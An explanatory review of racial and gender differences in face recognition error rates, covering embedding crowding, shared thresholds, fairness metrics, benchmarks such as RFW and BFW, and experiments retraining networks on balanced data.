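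Psychologists have a similar explanation for why people usually recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. According to *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019), they think that practice in telling similar faces apart tunes our perception to the features that vary most among those faces, and that these features are less useful for telling other faces apart. *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* provides some support from measurements of brain activity. The neural representations of own-race faces were farther apart than those of other-race faces, but only by 2.8% for East Asian participants and 1.4% for white ones.

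### Measuring how crowded a group is

One simple measure of crowding is the angle between the most similar people in each group, which Wang and Deng found was wider for Caucasians than for Asians. *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used two other measures to study VGG-Face, an older recognition network whose training set was 87% white, about 10% Black and 2% Asian. The researchers gave the network new faces of 100 people from each group, then calculated how similar each person's representation was to those of others in the group, and how far it was from the average of all the faces. White faces were the most spread out on both measures. The network also identified people more accurately if their representations were farther from the average (a correlation of 0.58).

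That correlation is expected, because a face with many near neighbours is easy to confuse with them, but it doesn't explain why some faces have more neighbours than others. Black faces were more crowded than Asian faces, although the training set had about four times as many Black people as Asian people. A group's share of the training data therefore can't be the only thing that determines how crowded its faces are.

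The result also seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found that the common groups were the crowded ones. Tian and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to the different measures. The most likely explanation is that Cao and colleagues measured the centres of people in the training set, while Tian and colleagues measured faces that were new to the network. A group with many members fills its part of the sphere with training centres, and learning to separate them gives the network features that also spread out people from that group it has not seen.

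A single measure of how spread out a group's faces are can miss crowding within the group. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021), for example, averages the distance between each face and the mean of its group. But Kolla and Savadamuthu found that the Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces in RFW each form two clusters, one of men and one of women. If a group's two clusters are tight but far apart, the average distance is high even though the faces within each cluster are crowded together.

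Local density avoids this problem because it depends only on a face's close neighbours. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) calculates it with a reference set of 54,000 people from Glint360K, with equal numbers from each combination of race and gender. Each person has one embedding, averaged over all their pictures. The balance is important because an Indian face would have few close neighbours in a mostly Caucasian reference set, so its local density would be underestimated.

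For any new face, they find the 128 nearest people in the reference set, average their embeddings and take the length of the result, r. If the neighbours all point in the same direction, r is 1, and the more they spread out, the shorter the average becomes. With only two neighbours, for example, r is 0.87 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0.71 if they are 90 degrees apart. The density, κ, is then:

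κ = r(d − r²) / (1 − r²)

where d is the length of an embedding, here 512. As r approaches 1, κ rises steeply.

In 512 dimensions, the embeddings of different people are nearly all at right angles to each other, so r is almost the same for every face. To make the differences between faces visible, 60 degrees is subtracted from the angle between each pair of neighbours before r is calculated.

With this measure, Bultygov and colleagues found higher densities around non-Caucasian faces and around women's faces. They also measured how tightly each person's own photographs cluster, and found little difference between racial groups. This suggests that the groups differ mainly in how similarly the model represents different people, and much less in how consistently it represents one person. If so, crowding should mostly cause false matches, rather than failures to match two photographs of the same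 person.

### One threshold for everyone

An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody, so even a small difference in crowding can produce very different false match rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of different-person pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each of two groups. The mean score is 0.02 in the first group and 0.07 in the second, because the second group's faces are more crowded. The operator sets the threshold at 0.267.

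| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of different-person pairs | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Distance from mean to threshold, in standard deviations | 3.09 | 2.46 |
| False match rate | 0.1% | 0.69% |
| Chance of at least one false match in a search of 100 strangers | about 10% | about 50% |

The last row assumes that all 100 strangers belong to the same group as the person in the picture and that each comparison is independent. The chance that none of them matches is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, in the first group and 0.9931¹⁰⁰, or about 50%, in the second. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) makes the same point about real systems, particularly those that search large galleries.

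Stricter thresholds make the inequality worse. Raising the threshold to about 0.40 lowers the first group's false match rate to one in a million and the second group's to about 18 in a million, so the ratio between them grows from 7 to 18. Real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the mean, but the ratio will usually grow when one group's scores are simply higher than another's.

The operator could instead choose a threshold that suits the second group. At 0.317, the second group's false match rate is 0.1% and the first group's is about 0.01%, but the stricter threshold also produces more false non-matches, as it usually does.

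Scores can also differ in ways other than crowding. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) presents an ArcFace model's scores for Caucasians, African Americans and Asians. In all three groups, different-person pairs scored higher for women than for men, and same-person pairs scored lower. No single threshold can then give women the same two error rates as men, because women's same-person and different-person scores lie closer together.

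### Misleading cues in attribute models

An attribute model chooses among only a few labels, so it doesn't have to tell thousands of people apart. A skewed training set can still cause errors by making some features of a picture seem to predict a label more reliably than they do. For example, long hair and make-up may predict the label "female" well among the celebrities in the training set but much less well among other people.

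The weighted average from the start of this section explains why training might favour such a cue. In another invented example, a classifier labels faces as male or female, and half the people in each group are women. In the majority group, 90% of women and 10% of men have long hair. In the minority group, 40% of women and 10% of men do. A rule based only on hair length is right for 90% of the majority and 65% of the minority. A rule based on face shape is right for 85% of both groups.

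If the majority supplies 85% of the training images, the hair rule is right for 86.25% of them, slightly more than the shape rule. Training will therefore select the hair rule, and the classifier will label 60% of the minority's women as men. If each group supplies half the images, the hair rule is right for only 77.5%, and training will select the shape rule. With these numbers, training selects the hair rule once the majority's share exceeds 80%.

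A real network can use more than one rule. It could use hair for the majority and shape for the minority, if it could tell the groups apart and had enough minority images to learn from. The groups would then no longer compete over a single rule, and how heavily each was weighted would matter much less. The animals and vehicles in the experiment by Rolf and colleagues are a rough parallel. The features that distinguished planes from cars apparently did not help the network distinguish birds from horses, so it had to learn that from pictures of birds and horses.

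The majority in a training set can share a feature other than race, such as make-up. If most women in a celebrity dataset wear make-up, a classifier may learn to rely on it and then fail on women of any race who wear none. These failures would come from the Western or celebrity look of the photographs, so adding more Black and Asian film stars would do little to prevent them. Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on such a cue by changing only the hair or make-up in a picture and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

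### Other reasons why faces might be crowded

A skewed training set could cause unequal errors in these ways, but that doesn't prove the skew causes them in practice, because other factors can also make a model rate different people's faces as similar.

Lighting can also contribute to unequal errors. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that pairs of photos of different people received higher similarity scores when both photos were badly under- or overexposed. If cameras expose dark skin poorly more often, a model could mistake two dark-skinned people for the same person more often, even if its training set were perfectly balanced.

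Image quality varies between groups too. Kolla and Savadamuthu scored the training images in BUPT-Balancedface with quality-assessment software. Asian faces had the lowest average score (66.6) and African faces the highest (71.6). Poor image quality might therefore explain some of the crowding of Asian faces, but not of African faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu point out that the software may itself be biased.

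The make-up of the test set can also produce apparent crowding. Using gender-recognition software, Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up only 1.6% of the African group in RFW, against 25% to 32% of the other groups. Models rarely confuse a man with a woman, and about 40% of randomly chosen pairs in the Caucasian group would be one man and one woman, compared with only about 3% in the African group. If these mixed pairs never produced false matches, this difference alone would make the African group's false match rate about 1.6 times the Caucasian group's. However, Wang and colleagues found no significant gender difference between RFW's groups when they checked with Face++, so one of the two estimates must be wrong.

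Some groups' faces might also be harder to tell apart whatever the training data. Wang and colleagues concluded this because differences between groups remained after they trained on balanced data. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* describes the opposite view among psychologists, that faces of all races should be equally recognisable to anyone who uses the right features.

A causal test would involve training several networks on datasets that differ only in how many people come from each group, then measuring both crowding and errors on the same new faces. Existing results from retrained networks are mixed. When Kolla and Savadamuthu trained on mostly Caucasian data, Caucasians needed the lowest similarity threshold to keep false matches at 0.1%, as expected if their faces were the most spread out. After training on BUPT-Balancedface, the thresholds were similar for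 all four groups. But when Bultygov and colleagues trained a different model on the same balanced dataset, its false match rates at a shared threshold were still far from equal.

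## How unequal are the errors of face recognition models?

When an operator applies one threshold to everyone, recent models trained on celebrity datasets wrongly match two different African, Asian or Indian people about five to nine times as often as two different Caucasians. Bultygov and colleagues measured this in September 2026 on RFW, a benchmark of four racial groups taken from MS-Celeb-1M. The same models average 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy on RFW's standard test, and each group scores within about one percentage point of the average. The differences are smaller there because the standard test gives each group its own threshold.

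### RFW and its results in 2019

Wang and colleagues cleaned RFW's photographs by hand. The finished benchmark has 2,959 Caucasians, 2,995 Africans, 2,984 Indians and 2,492 Asians, with about 10,000 images in each group. They wanted to test models on people who were not in the models' training data, so they searched CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2 for the person most similar to each RFW celebrity. If the two were the same person, they deleted that celebrity from RFW.

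Comparing all the images within a group gives about 14,000 same-person pairs and 50 million different-person pairs. For quicker tests, Wang and colleagues picked 6,000 pairs from each group, half of them same-person pairs, so guessing would give a score of 50%. They chose difficult pairs, such as two very different pictures of one actor or pictures of two actors who look alike, because the best models already scored above 99% on LFW.

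| System tested in 2019 | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 92.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Microsoft | 87.6% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 75.8% |
| Amazon | 90.5% | 87.2% | 84.9% | 86.3% |
| Face++ | 93.9% | 88.6% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Baidu | 89.1% | 86.5% | 90.3% | 78.0% |

The ArcFace model scored 99.4% on LFW, but on RFW it got about 8% of the Caucasian pairs wrong, 15% of the African pairs and 16% of the Asian pairs. Three of the four commercial services made about twice as many errors on African pairs as on Caucasian pairs, while Amazon's made about 1.4 times as many. Face++ and Baidu, the two Chinese services, did better on Asian faces than the two American ones. In Wang and colleagues' figures, Baidu scored slightly higher on Asians than on Caucasians, although they wrote that every system performed best on Caucasians.

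These percentages come from unusually difficult pairs, so they do not measure how often a system would make mistakes in ordinary use. They are also seven years old, and models have improved greatly since.

### One threshold for everyone in 2026

Bultygov and colleagues used the 50 million different-person pairs in each group. They set a threshold at which a model wrongly matched 0.1% of the Caucasian pairs, then applied it to the other groups. The last three columns of the table give each group's false match rate as a multiple of the Caucasian rate. The accuracy figures come from RFW's 6,000 difficult pairs per group. AdaFace is a newer loss similar to ArcFace.

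| Model and training data | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between groups | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, 50 layers, Glint360K | 98.61% | 0.53 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| AdaFace, 50 layers, WebFace4M | 97.57% | 0.67 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| AdaFace, 100 layers, WebFace4M | 98.45% | 0.63 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| AdaFace, 100 layers, WebFace12M | 98.88% | 0.34 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

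Even the model in the last row, which has the smallest differences, would produce about 330,000 false matches among the African pairs, compared with 50,000 among the Caucasian pairs. Doubling the depth of the network raised average accuracy by almost a percentage point but hardly changed the ratios. Training on WebFace12M instead of WebFace4M lowered all three ratios by 8% to 17%.

Bultygov and colleagues also tested three models on RB-WebFace, a benchmark drawn from WebFace42M. The ratios there ranged from 2.7 to 10, so the inequality also appears outside RFW.

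### Why accuracy hides the difference

For each group, RFW's standard test uses the threshold that best separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs. If one group's scores are all higher than another's, its threshold moves up with them.

In the earlier invented example, the different-person scores of two groups average 0.02 and 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If same-person scores are also 0.05 higher in the second group, averaging 0.52 and 0.57 with the same standard deviation, the best threshold is 0.27 for the first group and 0.32 for the second. With these thresholds, accuracy is 99.91% in both groups, so the model looks perfectly fair.

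If the operator uses a threshold of 0.27 for everyone, the false match rate is 0.09% in the first group and 0.62% in the second, about seven times as high. The second group's accuracy still falls only to 99.69%, because accuracy combines both kinds of error and this group has almost no false non-matches.

Operators can rarely use separate thresholds, because they would have to know which group a person belongs to before comparing the faces. A low spread in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's error rates will be similar across groups in use. Ranking models by spread can even put them in the wrong order. The Glint360K model in the table has a smaller spread than the 50-layer WebFace4M model (0.53 against 0.67), but higher false match ratios for all three groups.

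*Face Recognition* (Robinson, Livitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced BFW, a benchmark of 800 people from VGGFace2 in eight equal groups by ethnicity and gender. In its tests, a model trained on CASIA-WebFace had about twice the false match rate for some groups as for others when all groups shared one threshold. The differences almost disappeared when each group had its own threshold.

### Comparing measures of bias

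Researchers often want to summarise the inequality between groups' false match rates in one number. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) compares four ways of doing so. The table shows the result of each for the AdaFace model trained on WebFace12M, which had false match rates of 0.10% for Caucasians, 0.67% for Africans, 0.48% for Asians and 0.54% for Indians.

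| Measure | Calculation | Result | Value if all groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Highest rate minus lowest rate | 0.57 percentage points | 0 |
| Ratio | Highest rate divided by lowest rate | 6.7 | 1 |
| Ratio to the geometric mean | Highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates | 1.8 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | Formula below | 0.25 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is:

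G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2K Σᵢ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the false match rate of group i, and K is the number of groups.

The difference between groups' false match rates depends heavily on the threshold. A stricter threshold lowers every rate, so the difference shrinks even if one group's rate is still seven times another's. The ratio avoids this problem, but it is unstable when a group has almost no false matches and infinite when it has none. Dividing by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates is less sensitive to one very low rate, but a single zero still makes the result infinite.

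The Gini coefficient stays finite, but it can understate inequality when one group does well and all the others do badly, which is the usual pattern on RFW. If one group has a false match rate of 0.1% and three have 0.6%, the coefficient is 0.20. If three groups have 0.1% and one has 0.6%, it is 0.42. The ratio to the geometric mean has the same weakness.

A very inaccurate model can also look fair. Öztürk and colleagues asked nine multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, how likely it was that two faces belonged to the same person. They excluded one model because it gave only two different scores. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient (0.02) because it was practically guessing. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, both were about 49%. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had error rates of 29% and a Gini coefficient of 0.29.

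An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, has covered such tests since 2024. It recommends one threshold for all groups, according to Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They report that most researchers still use a separate threshold for each group, and they call the results "overly optimistic".

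In tests by Linghu and colleagues, the two methods disagreed about which of two networks was more equal. They trained ArcFace networks with 50 and 100 layers on the same data. On RFW, the larger network had higher average accuracy (96.0% against 95.4%) and a smaller standard deviation between groups (0.67 against 0.93). But at one threshold, its Gini coefficient for false matches was 0.88, against 0.64 for the smaller network. Linghu and colleagues rescale the coefficient so that its maximum is 1, so their values are not directly comparable with those from the formula above, which can reach only 0.75 with four groups.

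The rise from 0.64 to 0.88 probably depends on very few errors. The coefficients that Linghu and colleagues report for RFW are about 0.06 apart, as they would be if each came from 11 false matches across the four groups. With so few, the whole rise could occur if two false matches had fallen in different groups. But the larger network also had a higher coefficient on BFW and on VGGFace2's test images. The VGGFace2 result is more reliable because they compared all the images within each group.

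### Surveillance images and passport photos

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested eight recognition systems in conditions closer to police work. One was a commercial system that forensic laboratories use, and most of the others were trained on celebrity datasets. Geradts generated passport photos, surveillance stills and video of 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. For each type of image, a single threshold gave an overall false match rate of 0.1%.

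The groups hardly differed on the passport photos. On surveillance stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate, while European faces had almost no false matches. The groups with the worst results were largely the same across systems. Correcting for image quality, age, gender and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on the scores by only about a sixth.

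The passport result may be too reassuring, because Geradts first removed artificial people whose passport photos were too similar to somebody else's. Those were the photos most likely to produce false matches. For one image generator, this filtering removed 70% of the West African candidates but 26% of the Northern European ones.

Artificial faces also make the size of the differences uncertain. The artificial faces in non-white groups resembled each other more than real faces do, and using a second generator roughly halved one measure of the inequality. Geradts therefore repeated the tests on real celebrities from BFW and RFW. The table shows each group's false match rate as a multiple of the average. The figures are averaged over six openly available systems, again with one threshold for everybody.

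| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White or Caucasian | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the lowest false match rate on both benchmarks. On RFW, African faces had about 12 times as many false matches as white faces, an even larger gap than Bultygov and colleagues found. The images were ordinary web photographs, most of them much clearer than surveillance stills, so clear images alone do not make error rates equal across groups.

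Newer systems were more accurate but not fairer. To compare them, Geradts converted their similarity scores into likelihood ratios, which forensic experts use to express the strength of evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show two different people. If a laboratory uses the same conversion for everyone, it overstates the evidence for groups in which images of different people tend to get high scores.

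On the artificial surveillance images and video, this error differed by more than a factor of five between Indonesian and Northern European faces. The newest system, a version of AdaFace trained on WebFace12M, gave the most reliable likelihood ratios on still images but had the largest differences between groups on video.

### Failing to recognise the same person

When a model represents different people's faces too similarly, the main result is false matches, but false non-match rates also differ between groups. Bultygov and colleagues tested their most accurate model with a separate threshold for each RFW group, chosen to give every group a false match rate of 0.01%. The model then missed 0.5% of Caucasian same-person pairs, 1.0% of African pairs, 1.5% of Indian pairs and 2.0% of Asian pairs. Equalising the false match rates had shifted some of the inequality to false non-matches.

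When one threshold is used for everyone, a group can have a high rate of one kind of error and a low rate of the other. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) tested models on 720 people from VGGFace2, 90 in each of eight groups. An ArcFace model trained on Glint360K failed to match 10.0% of same-person pairs for Asian women, 4.2% for white women and 1.2% for white men. The rate was 2.0% for Black women and 1.4% for Indian women, though both groups had far more false matches than white women in another of the paper's tests.

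The largest gap in false non-matches appears in photographs of people who are not celebrities. For *Masked Face Recognition Challenge*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021) collected 1.6 million photographs of 242,143 such people. At a false match rate of one in a million, their best ArcFace model, trained on Glint360K, missed 5.7% of Caucasian same-person pairs, 6.6% of South Asian pairs, 10.5% of African pairs and 27.5% of East Asian pairs. The East Asian photographs may have been harder to match, but others can't check this because the researchers kept the images private and did not say where they came from.

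Their results also show that whether a better model is more or less unequal can depend on the measure. Across the eight models they trained without artificial masks, the false non-match rate for Caucasians fell from 24.9% with the weakest model to 5.7% with the strongest. For East Asians it fell from 56.1% to 27.5%. The difference between the groups shrank from 31 to 22 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates grew from 2.3 to 4.8.

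### What a test set of celebrities can miss

On LFW, the same eight models all scored between 99.77% and 99.85%. On the private test, they recognised between 68% and 91% of same-person pairs across all groups, depending on the model. A test that is too easy can hide large differences between models, as well as differences between groups. RFW's difficult pairs were meant to avoid this, but a benchmark made of celebrity photos has other problems.

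Some models tested on RFW may have been trained on the people in it. Wang and colleagues checked RFW for overlap with CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2, but Glint360K and WebFace260M build on MS-Celeb-1M, so models trained on them were probably trained on many of the people in RFW. Geradts left one model out of the RFW test for this reason. Models are unusually good at telling apart people they were trained on, and if this helps some groups more than others, the error ratios on RFW could be too high or too low.

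A dataset with equal numbers of people from each group may also have better photographs of some groups than of others. Wu and Bowyer built a test set from VGGFace2 images that were sharp, well lit and taken from the front, and used software to remove images that seemed to have the wrong name. They set the match threshold using white men, then compared other groups' false match rates with the rate for white men. In a random sample of VGGFace2, the rate for Asian women was 27 times that for white men, but in the controlled set it was 16 times. For Black women, the ratio hardly changed, from 31 to 30. Poor photographs and wrong names seem to explain part of the gap for some groups but very little of it for others.

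The results also depend on which celebrities are in the test. In Geradts's tests, Black faces had fewer false matches than average on BFW but the most of any group on RFW. The Glint360K model tested by Bultygov and colleagues had 8.8 times as many false matches for Africans as for Caucasians on RFW, but 3.7 times as many on RB-WebFace. For Asians, the ratio was higher on RB-WebFace, at 10 compared with 7.7 on RFW.

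Gender may be part of the explanation. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that RFW's African group is nearly all men. If so, that could account for a factor of about 1.6, but the Glint360K model would still have a ratio of more than five.

The reversal was even greater in the multimodal models. Öztürk and colleagues found that African faces had the highest error rates on RFW in all eight models that gave usable scores. On IJB-C, a benchmark of photographs and video frames, Caucasian faces had the highest error rates in five of the eight. These comparisons used a separate threshold for each group, and the African group on IJB-C had only about 670 pairs.

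Tests on ordinary people would avoid some of these problems. Geradts also used FairFace, whose photographs come mostly from Flickr. For seven openly available systems, the highest group false match rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest, a smaller gap than on RFW. For the commercial system, the ratio was 8.7. Its rate was highest for Indian faces and lowest for white faces.

FairFace does not record who is in each picture, so two photographs of the same person can be counted as a false match. Geradts excluded suspiciously similar pairs, but the result depended heavily on the similarity cut-off. Raising it slightly increased the commercial system's ratio from 8.7 to 15.7.

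## Is the training data really the cause?

The training data are one cause of the inequality, but probably not the only one. Retraining a network on a different mix of people shifts its errors between groups. Yet training on equal numbers of people from each group has rarely produced equal errors. In the experiment most directly relevant to celebrity datasets, balancing the data removed roughly half of the relative disadvantage of African and Asian faces.

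### Retraining on a balanced dataset

Wang and colleagues, who built RFW, trained a 34-layer ArcFace network on CASIA-WebFace, then trained the same network in the same way on Equalizedface, a new dataset with 3,500 people from each of RFW's four groups. The two datasets are similar in size, with about 500,000 images of 10,000 people in CASIA-WebFace and 590,000 images of 14,000 people in Equalizedface. The team also trained four networks, each on 7,000 people from a single group, and tested each one on that group.

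| Training data | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 92.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Equalizedface | 93.9% | 93.0% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| 7,000 people from the tested group only | 93.7% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

With the balanced data, errors fell by about 40% for Indian, Asian and African faces. Accuracy on Indian faces came close to accuracy on Caucasian faces, but accuracy on Asian and African faces was still about three percentage points below the Caucasian figure.

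The Caucasian result suggests that the racial mix was not the only thing that changed. CASIA-WebFace has about 8,900 Caucasians and Equalizedface only 3,500, yet the network trained on Equalizedface made 23% fewer errors on Caucasian faces. One possible reason is that Equalizedface has about a third more people. Another is that its photographs may look more like the test pictures, because Equalizedface and RFW both drew on the Freebase list of celebrities, whereas CASIA-WebFace came from IMDb. The network trained on Equalizedface was also better at matching photographs taken at different ages (95.2% against 93.4%) but worse at matching frontal views with profiles (92.7% against 93.9%). Neither test concerns race, so the two datasets must differ in other ways too.

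The gains also bear little relation to how many people the team added to each group. Equalizedface has about three times as many Africans as CASIA-WebFace and about 20 times as many Indians, but errors fell by the same proportion for both groups. If a shortage of examples had been the whole problem, errors should have fallen much more for Indians.

The team trained each single-group network on 7,000 people from one group and tested it on the same group. The Caucasian network still scored 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points higher than the others. That gap must come from something other than each group's share of the training data, such as the photographs, the choice of test pairs or the faces themselves.

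Wang and colleagues suggest that features are harder to extract from darker skin, especially in poor light. This doesn't fit their own results very well, because the balanced network was more accurate on Indian faces than on Asian faces, even though the Asian group is mostly East Asian and generally lighter-skinned.

Similar experiments with gender also had mixed results. Albiero and colleagues trained networks on parts of VGGFace2 and MS1MV2 with equal numbers of men and women, as described in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) reports that balanced training made the gender gap smaller, but same-person and different-person scores remained farther apart for men than for women.

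### Western and East Asian algorithms

Companies rarely publish their training data, so some researchers have compared algorithms by where their developers work. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, used 13 algorithms entered in a US government test in 2006. Eight came from France, Germany and the United States, and five from China, Japan and Korea. The researchers averaged the similarity scores within each region to make one Western and one East Asian algorithm.

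Both algorithms compared the same pairs of photographs of people aged 18 to 35, about 205,000 East Asian pairs and 3.4 million Caucasian pairs. At the low false match rates needed for security systems, the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces. The photographs probably don't explain this reversal, because if bad lighting had made the East Asian pictures harder to match, both algorithms should have done worse on them.

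A second experiment used only 40 pairs from each group, with the same mix of men and women and the same age range, and measured accuracy over all thresholds rather than just the strict ones. This time both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western algorithm. Which group had better results therefore depended partly on the test, but in both experiments the Western algorithm favoured Caucasian faces more than the East Asian one did.

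Phillips and colleagues wrote that they had "no direct knowledge" of how much each algorithm had trained on different races. All the teams had taken part in an earlier US project whose images were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and they probably used its training images. The East Asian teams may also have used more East Asian faces of their own, but this is a guess. *Racial Bias within Face Recognition*, a 2024 survey by Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, describes the algorithms as trained on locally gathered datasets, but the Phillips paper does not establish this. The algorithms are also older than the celebrity datasets researchers use now.

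NIST published a much larger study of demographic differences in 2019. Its main result, according to Geradts, was that false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and in many algorithms they were highest for African, East Asian and South Asian faces. A number of algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. A headline in Ikeda's *NIST Face Recognition Study Finds That Algorithms Vary Greatly* described the biases as "regional". The commercial services tested on RFW fit this description, since the two Chinese ones did better on Asian faces than the two American ones.

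The NIST study does not explain the pattern. Its main author, Patrick Grother, said that "we do not explore what might cause these differentials" (quoted in infoDOCKET, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, 2019).

A developer's location is only a rough guide to its training data. Megvii and SenseTime are Chinese companies, but both used MS-Celeb-1M, which is about three-quarters Caucasian. A Chinese company may add private photographs of Chinese people. It may also test several versions of a model on Chinese faces and sell the one that does best, which would improve its results for East Asians without changing the training data. The regional pattern shows that developers' choices can alter which groups have the most errors, but it doesn't show which choices matter.

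### Networks trained on one group

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training the networks themselves. Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, trained one small network only on Caucasian faces and another only on Black faces. At a false match rate of 1%, the network trained on Caucasian faces recognised 79.2% of same-person pairs of Caucasian faces, and the network trained on Black faces recognised 28.9%. On pairs of Black faces, the Caucasian-trained network recognised 34.3% and the Black-trained network 84.3%.

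Most of this difference may have little to do with race. The Caucasian and Black photographs came from separate collections with different lighting and expressions, so testing a network on the other group also meant testing it on an unfamiliar kind of picture. Nagpal and colleagues therefore tested both networks on RFW's Caucasian faces, which came from neither collection. The network trained on Black faces still did worse, but by about 22%, compared with 64% in the original test.

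Gwilliam and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment with BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 7,000 people in each of the four groups. They trained each network on a single group and tested it on all four groups in RFW, repeating each run five times. The table shows the average accuracy of the ArcFace networks.

| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
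|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africans | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asians | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasians | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indians | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Africans and Caucasians were each recognised best by the network trained on their own group, as expected. But those two networks also recognised Asians better than the network trained on Asians did, and Indians better than the network trained on Indians did.

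Something seems to have been wrong with Gwilliam and colleagues' Asian and Indian training pictures, or with how they prepared them. Wang and colleagues also trained on 7,000 Asians but reached 91.3% on Asian faces, almost 20 percentage points higher. The difference was about 15 points for Indian faces, but only about five for African and Caucasian faces.

Face size may be the reason. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training set than in RFW, while African and Caucasian faces filled about the same share in both. They resized every picture to 128 by 128 pixels, apparently without first cropping it to the face. Wang and colleagues aligned the eyes, nose and mouth and then cropped the picture, which would remove most of the difference in size.

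### Eighty-nine mixtures

Gwilliam and colleagues then tried 89 training sets with different proportions of the four groups. Every set had 5,000 people and 18 images of each, or 90,000 images in all. They measured inequality as the variance of the four groups' accuracies, the average squared distance from their mean. A variance of zero would mean that all four groups had the same accuracy. These are some of the results for ArcFace:

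| Training mixture | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| All African | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
| All Asian | 55.7% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 61.8% | 14.2 |
| All Caucasian | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.9 |
| All Indian | 58.4% | 66.2% | 70.6% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 35.2 |
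| 60% African, 13.3% each of the others | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 9.5 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

Training only on African faces produced slightly higher mean accuracy and lower variance across groups than training on equal shares of each group.

The mixture of one-quarter Africans and three-quarters Asians had by far the lowest variance, at only 0.6, but all four groups did worse than with equal shares. Caucasians lost almost nine percentage points and Africans 0.2. Few people would call this system fairer, despite its low variance.

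Training only on African faces made accuracy more equal across groups than training on equal shares, partly because Caucasian accuracy fell by 3.4 points, but also because African accuracy rose by 7.2. With the 60% African mixture, African accuracy rose by more than four points and no other group's accuracy fell, so greater equality doesn't require lower accuracy for any group.

Small differences between mixtures mean little, however. With 6,000 test pairs per group, chance can easily move each group's accuracy by half a percentage point, and the variance exaggerates such changes. For example, one training set of 5,000 people had 28% Africans and a variance of 12.2. Replacing about 80 of the Indians with Africans raised the African share to 30% and reduced the variance to 8.2. Gwilliam and colleagues present this second mixture as evidence that a slight skew is better than balance, but the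 improvement could be due to chance in a single training run.

The larger differences are too big to be due to chance, and they are strong evidence that the choice of training faces affects how unequal the errors are. After training only on Caucasians, the network was 17.7 points less accurate on Africans than on Caucasians. The gap was 9.0 points after training on equal shares of each group, and after training only on Africans, the network was 1.6 points more accurate on Africans than on Caucasians. The number of images, the network and the test pairs were the same each time. The gap that remained after training on equal shares is evidence against using equal shares as a remedy.

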